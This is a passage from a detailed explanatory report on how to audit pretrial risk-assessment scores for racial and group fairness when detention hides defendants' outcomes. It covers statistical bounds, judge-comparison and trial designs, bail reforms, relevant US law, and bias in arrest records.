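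To narrow the range, the researchers limited how much judges could disagree in their analysis, using data from panels of judges in São Paulo who rule on the same criminal appeals. They assumed that under the quota a stricter judge would detain at most 2.5 percent of the Black defendants whom a lenient judge would release. The misconduct rate among newly released Black defendants is then 45 to 58 percent. For white defendants, with a limit of 2.1 percent, it is 36 to 77 percent. Sampling error widens both ranges considerably. Judges may also disagree more in bail hearings that take a few minutes than in Brazilian appeals, and that would widen the ranges further.

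### Finding a better score whatever the missing outcomes are

Sometimes a court needs to know only whether another score would be better. US employment law has a similar test. Even a hiring practice that serves a legitimate purpose is unlawful if an alternative would serve it with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* formalizes this comparison using three numbers: the share of wrong predictions in each of two groups, and the gap between the two groups' flagging rates. A score is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no alternative does at least as well on all three and better on at least one.

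The paper's main proof treats the existing score's prediction as correct for every detained person. Detained people whom the score flagged count as people who would have committed misconduct, and detained low scorers count as people who would not have. This is the hardest possible case for an alternative score, so an alternative that still performs better would do so whatever the detained people would have done.

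For example, suppose a score flags 100 people in a group as likely to commit misconduct because of one recorded fact. Judges release 80 of them, and 20 of those 80 commit misconduct. The score is wrong about the other 60. A rival score that ignores the fact and flags none of these people is wrong about only 20, so it makes 40 fewer errors among those released. Even if all 20 detained people would have committed misconduct, the rival would still make 20 fewer errors overall. If judges had instead released 60 people, of whom 15 committed misconduct, the rival would make 30 fewer errors among those released but could make up to 40 more among those detained, so the audit couldn't determine which score makes fewer errors.

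The rival must also be at least as accurate in the other group, without widening the gap in flags. If any rival meets these conditions, the proof gives a formula for the one with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy, which does not use group membership as an input. If none does, the existing score could be on the frontier for some set of missing outcomes, but this is not evidence that it is on the frontier.

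This result lets an auditor reach a firm conclusion without assuming anything about why judges detained people. But fairness here means flagging an equal share of each group, which can be measured without outcomes, so the winning rival could still have very unequal error rates. The proof also requires that, for every combination of recorded facts, judges released some people who committed misconduct and some who did not, so it does not cover charges for which judges release nobody.

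The October 2026 draft contains no estimates from real data. Software, applications and a way to run this test on a finite sample are still in progress. The draft does include a finished estimator for the easier case in which release depends only on recorded facts. The estimator uses inverse probability weighting and comes with a statistical test for whether a better alternative exists.

### Treating judges and scores as faulty measurements

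Other researchers accept stronger assumptions to get a single number. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) uses 1,990 records from Prince William County, Virginia, for 2016 to 2019. The records did not include whether people missed hearings or were arrested again, even for those who were released.

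In place of outcomes, the researchers used two decisions: the recommendation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and the judge's choice. They treated both as imperfect measurements of misconduct potential, like two unreliable medical tests for the same disease. Their model has three parts, each a logistic regression:

1. Misconduct potential depends on earlier missed hearings, unemployment, drug history and earlier violent arrests.
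2. The VPRAI recommendation depends on misconduct potential and race.
3. The judge's decision depends on misconduct potential, race and the recommendation.

An algorithm then searches for the weights that make the recorded recommendations and decisions most likely. From these weights, the researchers estimate that 17.9 percent of defendants would commit misconduct. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, they estimate that judges detained 39.7 percent of white people and 51.4 percent of Black people. Among defendants who would commit misconduct, they estimate that the VPRAI recommended detention for 49.3 percent of white people and 86.0 percent of Black people.

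These numbers depend heavily on the misconduct rate. Judges detained 52.2 percent of the sample. If only 17.9 percent would have committed misconduct if released, then judges detained at least 42 percent of the others unnecessarily, even if they detained everyone who would have committed misconduct. If the true rate were 35 percent, that minimum would fall to 26 percent. The county's data contain no outcomes with which to check either rate.

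The model also assumes that the four recorded facts affect the VPRAI recommendation only through misconduct potential. But the VPRAI calculates its recommendation from facts such as criminal history, employment and drug use, so the hidden trait the algorithm found may resemble a high VPRAI score more than misconduct. This could explain why the VPRAI appears to be right about 99.6 percent of the people who would behave. The first part of the model omits race, so it assumes that Black and white defendants with the same four facts have equal risk. Any real difference in risk between them would show up as bias in the VPRAI or the judges.

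The model also shows signs of numerical trouble. Its equations have two equally good solutions, with "would commit misconduct" and "would not" swapped, and Hochstedler Webb and colleagues choose between them by assuming that the VPRAI does better than chance. For Black defendants who would commit misconduct despite a recommendation to release, the model estimates that judges detained 100 percent of them. The race coefficient behind that estimate is 15.6, with a standard error of 182.6. In simulations the method recovered the true misconduct rate almost exactly, but they generated the simulated data from the same model, so the simulations do not test whether the model suits a real court.

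### Selection models and imputation

Selection models at least use the outcomes of released people. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) drops the normal distribution assumed by the Chilean test's Heckman correction and allows for many recorded facts. In its model, a person is released if one weighted sum of facts exceeds an unobserved number U, and the outcome of interest occurs if another weighted sum exceeds an unobserved number V.

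The first step estimates the weights for release. The second step matches released people who have nearly the same release sum and nearly the same outcome sum, and adjusts the outcome weights until the matched people have similar outcomes. Matching on the release sum controls for selection because people with the same chance of release passed the same screening.

This works only if U and V are unrelated to the recorded facts. Like the Chilean correction, the method can therefore go wrong if judges' hidden reasons predict misconduct less well in one group than in another. It also produces weights rather than error rates, and turning the weights into misconduct rates for everyone requires the full distribution of V, which an auditor can learn from the data only for people whose records make release nearly certain. Khan and colleagues illustrate their method with police stops, and it is unknown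 how well it would work on bail data.

Imputation, which means predicting each missing outcome from recorded facts, is the simplest of these methods. Valdrighi and colleagues derive conditions under which it is safe. If an auditor wants to be sure that the true gap between two groups' misconduct rates is at most 4 points, it is enough that

- the gap after imputation is at most 2 points, and
- r(B) × e(B) − r(A) × e(A) is between −2 and 2 points,

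where r is again a group's share of missing outcomes and e the average error in predicting them. If 30 percent of each group is in jail, the prediction errors may differ between the groups by at most 6.7 points.

The second condition is difficult to check because nobody can observe the errors for detained people. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate a ceiling on those errors by applying inverse probability weighting to people whom earlier decisions accepted. Their algorithm also favors accepting a wider range of people, which provides data on types it would otherwise reject. In partly simulated data, it was about as fair and accurate as an algorithm with access to every outcome. But the ceiling, like any estimate based on weighting, fails when judges act on information that is not in the files. In the example where judges release B's safest flagged members, the second quantity is −8 points,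 and an auditor who calculated the ceiling from the released people would not detect this.

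## What changes once the score influences who is released?

Comparing strict and lenient judges is easiest when the score doesn't affect release decisions. A deployed score influences who is released, and therefore which outcomes the auditor can later observe. Its influence depends on how free judges are to ignore it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, arranges courts on a spectrum, from those that give judges no algorithmic information, to those that show them a prediction, to those that add a recommendation, to those where a rule dictates the decision.

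An auditor mainly needs to know what happens to people with high scores. Judges may treat the score as advice, release may depend on the score alone, or the score may set a default that judges can override.

### When the score is only advice

Among people who would score 4, a judge who doesn't see the score might detain some because of their long records. A judge who sees the score and trusts it has little reason to count the record again. The people with a 4 whom this judge still detains will differ from the others mostly in things the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, so weighting by score cannot correct for the difference.

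An auditor can therefore estimate calibration and error rates for all defendants only by using differences between judges. Otherwise, the auditor can only calculate bounds. The Chilean test is still valid under its usual conditions, but its model of who is released should include the score and any recommendation, because judges now respond to both.

Recommendations can also help the auditor. Kentucky judges already saw each defendant's risk level when a new policy in June 2011 recommended against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk, perhaps because judges expected less blame for mistakes that followed official advice.

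Two defendants with almost the same risk can thus have different chances of release because they fall on either side of a line, much as if they had been assigned different judges. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 people just above the line, of whom 14 commit misconduct, and 80 of 100 just below it, of whom 18 do. The extra 10 people released account for 4 more cases, a rate of 40 percent. This comparison estimates the missing outcomes only near the line, and only if nothing else changes there. Other things did change there in Kentucky, so Albright also had to compare cases from before and after the policy.

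### When the score alone decides

For detention, this arrangement is mostly hypothetical. One-sided versions exist, such as the Kentucky program that automatically released low-level arrestees.

Suppose a court released everyone who scored below a cutoff and detained everyone else. Everyone below the cutoff would then have an outcome, so an auditor could check calibration there by counting outcomes. The Chilean regression would need no selection correction in that range.

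The Heckman method estimates outcomes for detained people from similar people whom another judge released. If the court detained everyone above the cutoff, there would be no such released people. In the earlier group of 1,000 defendants, the score flags 400 people, and 120 of the other 600 would commit misconduct. If the court detained all 400, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 77 percent and the false positive rate from 0 to 45 percent.

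An auditor could extend the trend from lower scores. If misconduct rates are 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent at scores of 1 to 4, then 30 percent at 5 is a reasonable guess. But some facts might never appear among released people. In the PSA's scale for missed hearings, recent missed hearings alone can add four points, so a rule that detained everyone with four points or more would never release anyone who received all four for that fact. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) addresses the related problem of designing new scoring rules from data gathered under old ones, using a Wisconsin county's PSA as its case.

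The court could also release a small random sample of people above the cutoff. Releasing 20 of the 400 at random would give a rough but unbiased estimate of the misconduct rate for all 400. Judges would have to accept releasing some people who are too risky under the rule, which may conflict with a statute requiring them to protect the public.

### When judges can override the score

If the score sets a default, outcomes above the cutoff are observed only for people whom judges release against its advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score of 6 for new crime, about 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of these people and detained 12 percent of those the tool recommended releasing.

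Without further assumptions, the possible misconduct rates span 46 percentage points for people recommended for detention and 12 for everyone else. The usual way to narrow these ranges is to extrapolate across judges, which works well for low scores because many judges release nearly everyone who has one. There is much less data for scores of 6. Judges released roughly 3,300 people with that score, about 53 per judge, so chance alone would typically move each judge's misconduct rate by around 6 points, and by more within a racial group. The Chilean test has the same problem. An auditor should also run that test separately for people with a 6, since judges' hidden reasons for releasing someone against the recommendation may be more or less related to misconduct than their reasons for an ordinary release.

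Angelova and colleagues used the extrapolation to test whether overrides help. For each judge, they estimated the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the same number of people strictly in order of score. Judges' actual choices raised that rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the score on both accuracy and fairness. The result relies heavily on random assignment. Worst-case bounds that ignored it would have put the share of judges who do worse than the score between 0 and 98 percent.

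If judges overrode the score at random, the people they released against its advice would be a representative sample of everyone with that score. But skilled judges probably release people who are safer than average for their score, and judges who do worse than chance release riskier ones. An auditor who estimates risk from these releases could therefore err in either direction, depending on which judge heard the case.

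Overrides also differ by race. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges detained against the tool's recommendation were more likely to be non-white than those released in line with it. They also had more prior arrests and were more often homeless, so the raw difference does not isolate the effect of race. In a survey, however, the less accurate judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the accurate judges put more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. A court that audits its score but not its overrides could miss such disparities.

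### Supervision can make an accurate score look wrong

Courts often respond to a high score with supervision, reminders or other conditions. If these work, people with high scores will commit less misconduct than the score predicted.

Suppose a score of 5 correctly means a 40 percent chance of misconduct after release without supervision, for both group A and group B, and supervision lowers that chance to 30 percent. If judges supervise 20 percent of the released people with this score in A and 80 percent in B, the recorded misconduct rates will be 38 percent for A and 32 percent for B. An auditor checking calibration will conclude that the score overstates B's risk by 6 points relative to A's, although it correctly predicts both groups' risk without supervision. The Chilean test would likewise suggest that some hidden fact makes B safer. Lowering B's scores in response could lead judges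 to remove the supervision that produced the low rate.

Supervising both groups equally doesn't solve the problem if supervision affects them differently. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants by what they would do under each of two decisions, such as release with and without cash bail. Some would be rearrested under neither, some under both, some only without bail, and some only with it. An ordinary risk score measures what happens without the intervention, so it cannot separate a person the intervention would help from one who would be rearrested either way. For example, an accurate score might show that 40 of every 100 people in each group would be rearrested after release without supervision. If supervision would prevent 4 of those rearrests in group A and 20 in group B, supervising everyone would produce rearrest rates of 36 percent in A and 20 percent in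 B.

An auditor therefore has to define Y* for a particular kind of release and record the conditions each person received. Comparing only unsupervised people creates another selection problem, because judges choose whom to supervise.

Release conditions distort the comparison between groups only slightly when they have little effect on behavior. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin, would misbehave if released on a promise to return but not if released on low cash bail. If one group got cash bail 20 percentage points more often than another, this would distort the comparison by about 1 percentage point. The estimate doesn't cover supervision, which may work better or worse than bail.

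### Retraining on outcomes the score has shaped

Suppose 100 people have a recent missed hearing, and 50 of them would commit misconduct if released. The score adds points for a missed hearing, so judges release only the 40 who seem safest, and 8 of those commit misconduct. That is 20 percent, the same as the rate among people without a missed hearing. A designer who refits the score on released people will conclude that missed hearings don't matter and remove the points.

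Judges now see low scores for these defendants and release 90 of them, and 43 (48 percent) commit misconduct. The next refit restores the points, so the score can swing back and forth while the defendants stay the same. If judges are better at identifying safe people in one group than in the other, the refitted points will also fit one group's detained members less well than the other's.

Counting detained people as having behaved would make the problem worse, because the facts most likely to lead to detention would seem to prevent misconduct. A designer can reduce the problem by refitting the score with a selection correction or with cases from before it was introduced, though old cases go out of date. Another option is to keep withholding the score in some cases, as Dane County did for two and a half years. On January 3, 2020, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants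 in custody, which ended the comparison (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Judges who become more alike

A shared score may also shrink the differences in release rates between judges that the best audits depend on. Suppose four judges release 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants, and chance typically moves each judge's misconduct rate by 2 points. Fitting a straight line to the four judges' rates and extending it to full release gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the judges then follow the same score and their release rates become 74, 76, 78 and 80 percent, the standard error rises to about 10 points, even with the same number of cases. An error of that size is larger than most of the racial gaps an auditor would be looking for.

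The Chilean correction weakens for the same reason, since it too depends on variation in leniency.

A score doesn't necessarily make judges' decisions more alike, though. Some judges may follow it closely while others ignore it, and auditors can then use differences in how often judges override the score in place of differences in leniency. The mid-Atlantic city had used a pretrial tool since the mid-2000s, and Angelova and colleagues still found enough variation among its judges for their analysis. A court can check for this variation before it commissions an audit by plotting its judges' release rates from before and after it adopted the score.

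### The trial in Dane County

A randomized trial avoids some of these problems because chance decides which cases the score can influence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial that ran in Dane County, which includes Madison, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff numbered each case as it arrived and calculated the PSA for all of them, but shared it in only half, chosen essentially at random. In those hearings, the judicial officer, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer could all see the score, along with a recommendation that combined it with local policies.

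*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. The choice at these hearings was mainly between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant go without paying.

| Decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favored a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
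| Judge gave a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favored cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| All cash bail decisions | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The PSA brought decisions closer to its recommendations by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. It hardly changed how many people had to pay.

The final results, from Griffin and colleagues, show the same pattern. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 percent when the PSA was available, and the share who got low cash bail rose from 19 to 30 percent. But 28 percent of defendants with the PSA were arrested for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent without it, and chance could easily produce that difference. The researchers also found no significant change in missed hearings,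 days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. One is that bail deters few people. The other is that the PSA predicts poorly in Dane County, where missed hearings rose only slightly with the score. But the data on missed hearings cover only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so the true rise could be steeper if judges detained the riskiest people with high scores.

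### What random assignment reveals about errors

A trial can measure how the score changes the number of mistakes without measuring how many mistakes there are. Let N be the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond, and n the share who got one and behaved. The share who had to post bail unnecessarily is then N − n. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels:

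change in unnecessary bail = n (without the score) − n (with the score)

Suppose n is 60 percent without the score and 58 percent with it. Then the score causes two more unnecessary bail decisions for every 100 defendants, whatever N is. The false positive rate does depend on N, because it divides by N. If N is 65 percent, the rate rises from 8 to 11 percent, and if N is 85 percent, it rises from 29 to 32 percent. A court could therefore learn from a trial whether showing judges the PSA increased unnecessary bail more for Black than for white defendants, but not which group has the higher error rate.

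Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' errors for any outcome, overall or within the racial groups. But some defendants would get cash bail whether or not the judge saw the score, and neither half of the trial shows what they would have done on a signature bond. In effect, the trial compares two judges with nearly identical leniency. Each half gives a range about 25 percentage points wide for the overall misconduct rate, and the two ranges should largely coincide.

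The trial provides more evidence about a hypothetical court that always followed the PSA. The PSA was stricter than the judges, recommending cash bail in about 36 percent of cases. The files contain the outcome when the PSA recommended bail and the judge gave a signature bond, but not when the judge was stricter. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore bounded the effects, and they conclude that following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judges' own decisions, especially for non-white arrestees. Some of the corresponding results for white arrestees were not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't prove that the two groups differ. The data were interim.

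Which system is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed hearings, the judges did clearly better than the PSA only if an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to require bail from someone who then misses court. At the lower ratios tested, neither was clearly better.

The cancellation also requires that the score affect defendants only through the bail decision. The PSA's recommendation also covered supervision, and defense lawyers who saw it might have advised clients differently. Differences in supervision or legal advice could change behavior among people with the same bond.

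Repeat arrests are another difficulty. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains that a person re-enters the trial only if arrested again, which earlier decisions may have influenced. Several analyses therefore keep only first arrests. The same officers also handled cases with and without the score, so what they learned from one kind may have carried over to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) redistributes the Dane County cases among simulated judges and shows that the score's estimated effect depends partly on how a trial allocates cases among judges.

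### A trial where judges decide on paper

Imai and colleagues report a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The trial randomized defendants rather than cases, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group.

In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases, but judges granted it in only 18 percent of cases when they didn't see the score and 24 percent when they did.

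When judges decided without the score, 9.8 percent of people whom both the judge and the PSA would release were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of people for whom the PSA favored release but the judge set cash bail. These raw rates are consistent with judges noticing a risk that the PSA missed, but also with bail, or the time in jail that followed, making rearrest more likely.

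Utah is easier to audit than most courts because its judges make the first decision from a file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained nearly everything in that file, including the police officer's written account of the arrest, which they turned into variables with a language model. If the file contains everything that influenced the judge, weighting by recorded facts is valid, and an auditor could estimate what people with cash bail would have done if no bail had been set. The study mainly compares ways of deciding, not racial groups, but the same approach could support an audit of error rates.

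Doubts remain because judges could run their own online searches of criminal history, and because the trial excluded arrestees whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read. These excluded arrestees resemble the immigrants in Chile whose foreign records judges could not see.

### Reforms that release more people

A reform can reveal outcomes that no experiment with a risk score would. Illinois ended money bail in September 2023 under its Pretrial Fairness Act. Judges can now detain someone before trial only if prosecutors ask for it and prove it necessary. People who would once have stayed in jail because they could not pay bail now go home, and the court learns whether they return for their hearings.

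Suppose a county released 75 of every 100 defendants before such a reform and 90 afterward, and that 18 of the 75 and 24 of the 90 committed misconduct. The worst-case range for the overall misconduct rate narrows from 25 percentage points to 10. If the reform only added people to the released group, the 15 additional people account for 6 cases, a misconduct rate of 40 percent. An auditor could calculate scores for the pre-reform defendants from their files and repeat the subtraction for each score and group.

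But ending money bail can also lead to the detention of people who would previously have paid for their release. If the 15 extra releases are the net result of 20 people newly released and 5 newly detained, the misconduct rate among the 20 could be from 30 to 55 percent, depending on how many of the 5 would have committed misconduct.

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that nothing else changed. Policing, crime and court backlogs all changed in the years after the pandemic, and Illinois lets judges issue a summons instead of a warrant when someone misses a hearing. An audit that counts warrants could therefore show an improvement even if people missed just as many hearings.

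Evidence from other reforms suggests that courts can release more people without much more crime. CUNY ISLG's *Tracking Real-Life Cases, Data Shows Reforms Reduced Jail Populations without Spiking Crime* reports that about 2 percent of people released before trial returned with a new violent charge, the same share as before the reforms. The Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, found that crime or rearrest fell or rose negligibly in all 13 places it examined. The Safety and Justice Challenge's *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety* (2026) reports that recidivism fell at two sites after they cut their jail populations.

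But these are averages, which could stay the same even if two groups with the same score had very different risks. New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, also introduced the PSA as part of their reforms. As Liu and colleagues point out, the effect of a risk score is hard to separate from that of the reform movement that brought it in. A reform is most useful for an audit when it changes only the release rate and leaves the score the same.

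### Who has to audit, and what a disparity means in law

As of late 2026, the duty to audit a pretrial score comes mainly from state law and falls on the agencies and courts that use it. California requires validation every three years, covering accuracy as well as bias by gender, race and ethnicity. New York's Criminal Procedure Law requires pretrial tools to be free from discrimination and regularly revalidated, and the studies must be available to the public on request. Illinois courts may use a regularly validated tool but may not deny release based on it alone, and defendants may challenge its validity. Idaho requires openness about how a tool works, which lets outsiders examine it but does not require anyone to do so.

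California requires scientifically accepted methods but doesn't specify one for handling the missing outcomes. An agency can therefore comply with studies of released defendants only, which are what most validators produce. Federal law imposes no similar duty on state and local courts, and the White House's April 2025 memorandum on testing high-impact AI covers executive agencies, not courts.

Federal policy on disparities has moved in the opposite direction. Under the *Griggs* doctrine of *disparate impact*, a rule's effects can make it unlawful without proof of intent to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on the doctrine as far as the law allows (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination in programs that receive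 federal money.

Those rules had covered courts, jails and pretrial agencies with Justice Department grants. Only the government could enforce them, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private citizens could not sue under them. Their repeal removed the main federal route for challenging a risk score over its effects alone. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and *Griggs* still applies to employers because Congress wrote its standard into employment law in 1991.

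Some state laws still allow claims based on discriminatory effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets people sue state and local governments over methods that have a discriminatory effect by race. Elsewhere, a defendant who can prove an unwarranted disparity may have no claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a violation of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee requires proof of a discriminatory purpose.

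## What if recorded misconduct is itself a biased measure?

Even if a court released every defendant, so that detention hid no outcomes, an auditor would still have only the arrests police made and the missed hearings courts recorded. A judge who detains someone to protect the public is worried about new crimes, many of which police never learn about.

Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

share with a new arrest = share who offend × recording rate

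where the recording rate is the share of offenders whom police arrest. If this rate differs between groups, it can mislead an audit in either direction. Suppose an auditor compares defendants from two groups who all have a score of 4.

| | Share who offend | Recording rate | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased score, group A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Biased score, group B | 25% | 80% | 20% |
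| Fair score, group A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Fair score, group B | 40% | 80% | 32% |

The first score passes a calibration audit even though it rates members of B as just as risky as members of A, who offend much more. The second score is right about both groups, but in the audit it will appear to understate B's risk by 12 points. If the court raised B's scores in response, it would create a disparity.

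The first case is plausible because risk scores also use arrests as inputs. Suppose two people each have two arrests in the past four years, but police catch one in four of the first person's offenses and one in two of the second's. The first has then committed about eight offenses and the second about four. If both continue at the same pace, the first will commit two offenses next year and the second one, so each can expect half an arrest. A score based on past arrests will give them the same risk, and it will look accurate when checked against their future arrests.

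*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses similar reasoning to show that adding information can make a score worse. If police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, adding neighborhood to a score improves its predictions of arrest. But among people with equal arrest records, those from heavily policed areas have probably offended less, so adding neighborhood can worsen predictions of crime. The paper cites research in Seattle, where the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. An auditor who chooses between two scores by how accurately they predict rearrest could therefore choose the one that predicts crime less accurately.

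The error can also compound, since each new arrest raises the person's next score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a risk tool in Catalan prisons, notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to mitigate such feedback loops.

### What unequal recording would do to the Chilean test

In the Chilean test, Domínguez and colleagues found that immigrants and Chileans with the same file commit misconduct at nearly the same rate. They identify rearrests by the defendant's ID number, so the test compares recorded arrests rather than offenses.

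Suppose that, among people with the same file, 15 percent of Chileans and 15 percent of immigrants have a new arrest. If police arrest 50 percent of Chilean offenders but only 40 percent of immigrant offenders, then 30 percent of the Chileans and 37.5 percent of the immigrants are offending. The coefficient is zero, but immigrants are 7.5 percentage points more likely to offend. If police instead arrest 60 percent of immigrant offenders, the coefficient is still zero, but only 25 percent of immigrants are offending, 5 points less than the Chileans.

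If differences in risk affect release in Chile about as much as they do in New York, even the 7.5-point difference would explain only about 2 points of the 8.7-point release gap. Unequal recording could weaken the Chilean finding, but it would have to be extreme to overturn it.

Recorded misconduct could overstate or understate immigrants' actual misconduct, and it is hard to say which is more likely. Police may watch immigrants more closely, especially for drug offenses, which officers often discover by searching people. But if an immigrant's ID number changes between arrests, the second arrest may not appear in the first case's outcome. Under-recording would also make immigrants' earlier Chilean records look cleaner than they should, so the test may be matching people on records with the same fault.

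Population figures don't help much in detecting bias in recorded misconduct. A publication of Chile's public defender, the DPP, cites a study that found immigrants were 4.47 percent of the population in 2017 but only 2.36 percent of defendants. The gap could exist because immigrants commit fewer crimes or because police catch fewer of those who do.

### How much hidden reoffending would overturn a fairness finding?

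An auditor who doesn't know the recording rates can still ask how unequal they would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) did this for COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported from Florida records that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, and a lower false negative rate (the share of reoffenders a score fails to flag). Defenders of COMPAS replied that it was calibrated for rearrest.

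Fogliato and colleagues suppose that a share α of all white defendants reoffended without being arrested. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that there are no wrongful arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete, so α can also stand for the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants. They calculate the most extreme results possible without assuming anything about the hidden reoffenders' risk scores.

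COMPAS fails the calibration test under some arrangements if α is 4 percent and under all of them if α is 7 percent. Suppose 40 percent of white defendants have a new arrest and another 7 percent reoffend unnoticed. Police would need to be only about 15 percent less likely to arrest a white reoffender than a Black one to produce that 7 percent.

A second test, which compares the races at each of the ten COMPAS score levels, is even more fragile. Twenty hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, are enough to make it fail. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any level can be hidden, it takes 30.

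Hidden reoffending also affects the error rates, but COMPAS's error rates would still differ by race even if both groups really reoffended equally often, as they would if α were 12 percent. The recorded false positive rate for white defendants is 23 percent, and the false negative rate is 48 percent. Adding hidden white reoffenders narrows the racial gap in false positives only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23 percent of them, and narrows the gap in false negatives only if it flagged more than 52 percent. Both can't be true, so at least one gap must be wider than recorded, unless hidden white reoffending is so common that a gap reverses.

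Unequal recording can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overstate white offenders' risk. Of the 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded reoffense. The score would appear calibrated if another 1,001, at the right score levels, had reoffended without being recorded. They would make up only 6.9 percent of all white reoffenders, recorded and unrecorded.

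These calculations are hypothetical, and the evidence that recording is unequal varies by crime. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the limited research on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement isn't a major factor in arrests. For drugs, surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell them, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested. An audit that counts every kind of arrest is therefore more vulnerable to this bias than one that counts only violent arrests, but violent arrests are rare, so the results are less precise.

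The debate over whether fairness constraints reduce accuracy has the same weakness. Critics say that equalizing COMPAS's error rates makes it less accurate, so that more dangerous people go free. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object that this accuracy is measured against rearrest, and that part of the apparent loss may be the removal of racial bias in the arrest data. That is a good reason to doubt the measured loss, but showing that a constrained score predicts crime better would require a measure of crime without that bias.

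### Adding the offenses that police missed

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate the crimes missing from the records. They took 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores for each: the PSA's scores for new arrests and violent arrests, Virginia's VPRAI, and OGRS3, which predicts reconviction.

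They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense. Then they repeated the comparison with estimated crimes in place of arrests, in three steps:

1. They estimated arrest rates by race, sex and age from two national surveys. One asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving, and the other asks victims about crimes against them.
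2. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate the number of crimes. If a group has 100 arrests for an offense and an arrest rate of 5 percent, it committed about 2,000 such offenses, of which 1,900 are unrecorded.
3. They distributed the unrecorded crimes at random among the group's members, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offense.

The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each score's full range.

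| Score | People with similar arrests | People with similar estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A difference of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point on the PSA's scale from 1 to 6. This average difference is modest, but it could still move some people across a cutoff.

The size of the gap depends on several assumptions. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to a single county and relied on surveys that people may not answer honestly. In their main estimates, they also assigned all unrecorded crimes to people with an arrest record, though some of the offenders have surely never been arrested. When they instead used data to estimate the share committed by people with a record, the gaps were slightly smaller. When they multiplied Black people's arrest rates by five,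 the gaps roughly doubled. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because one survey had too few Hispanic cases.

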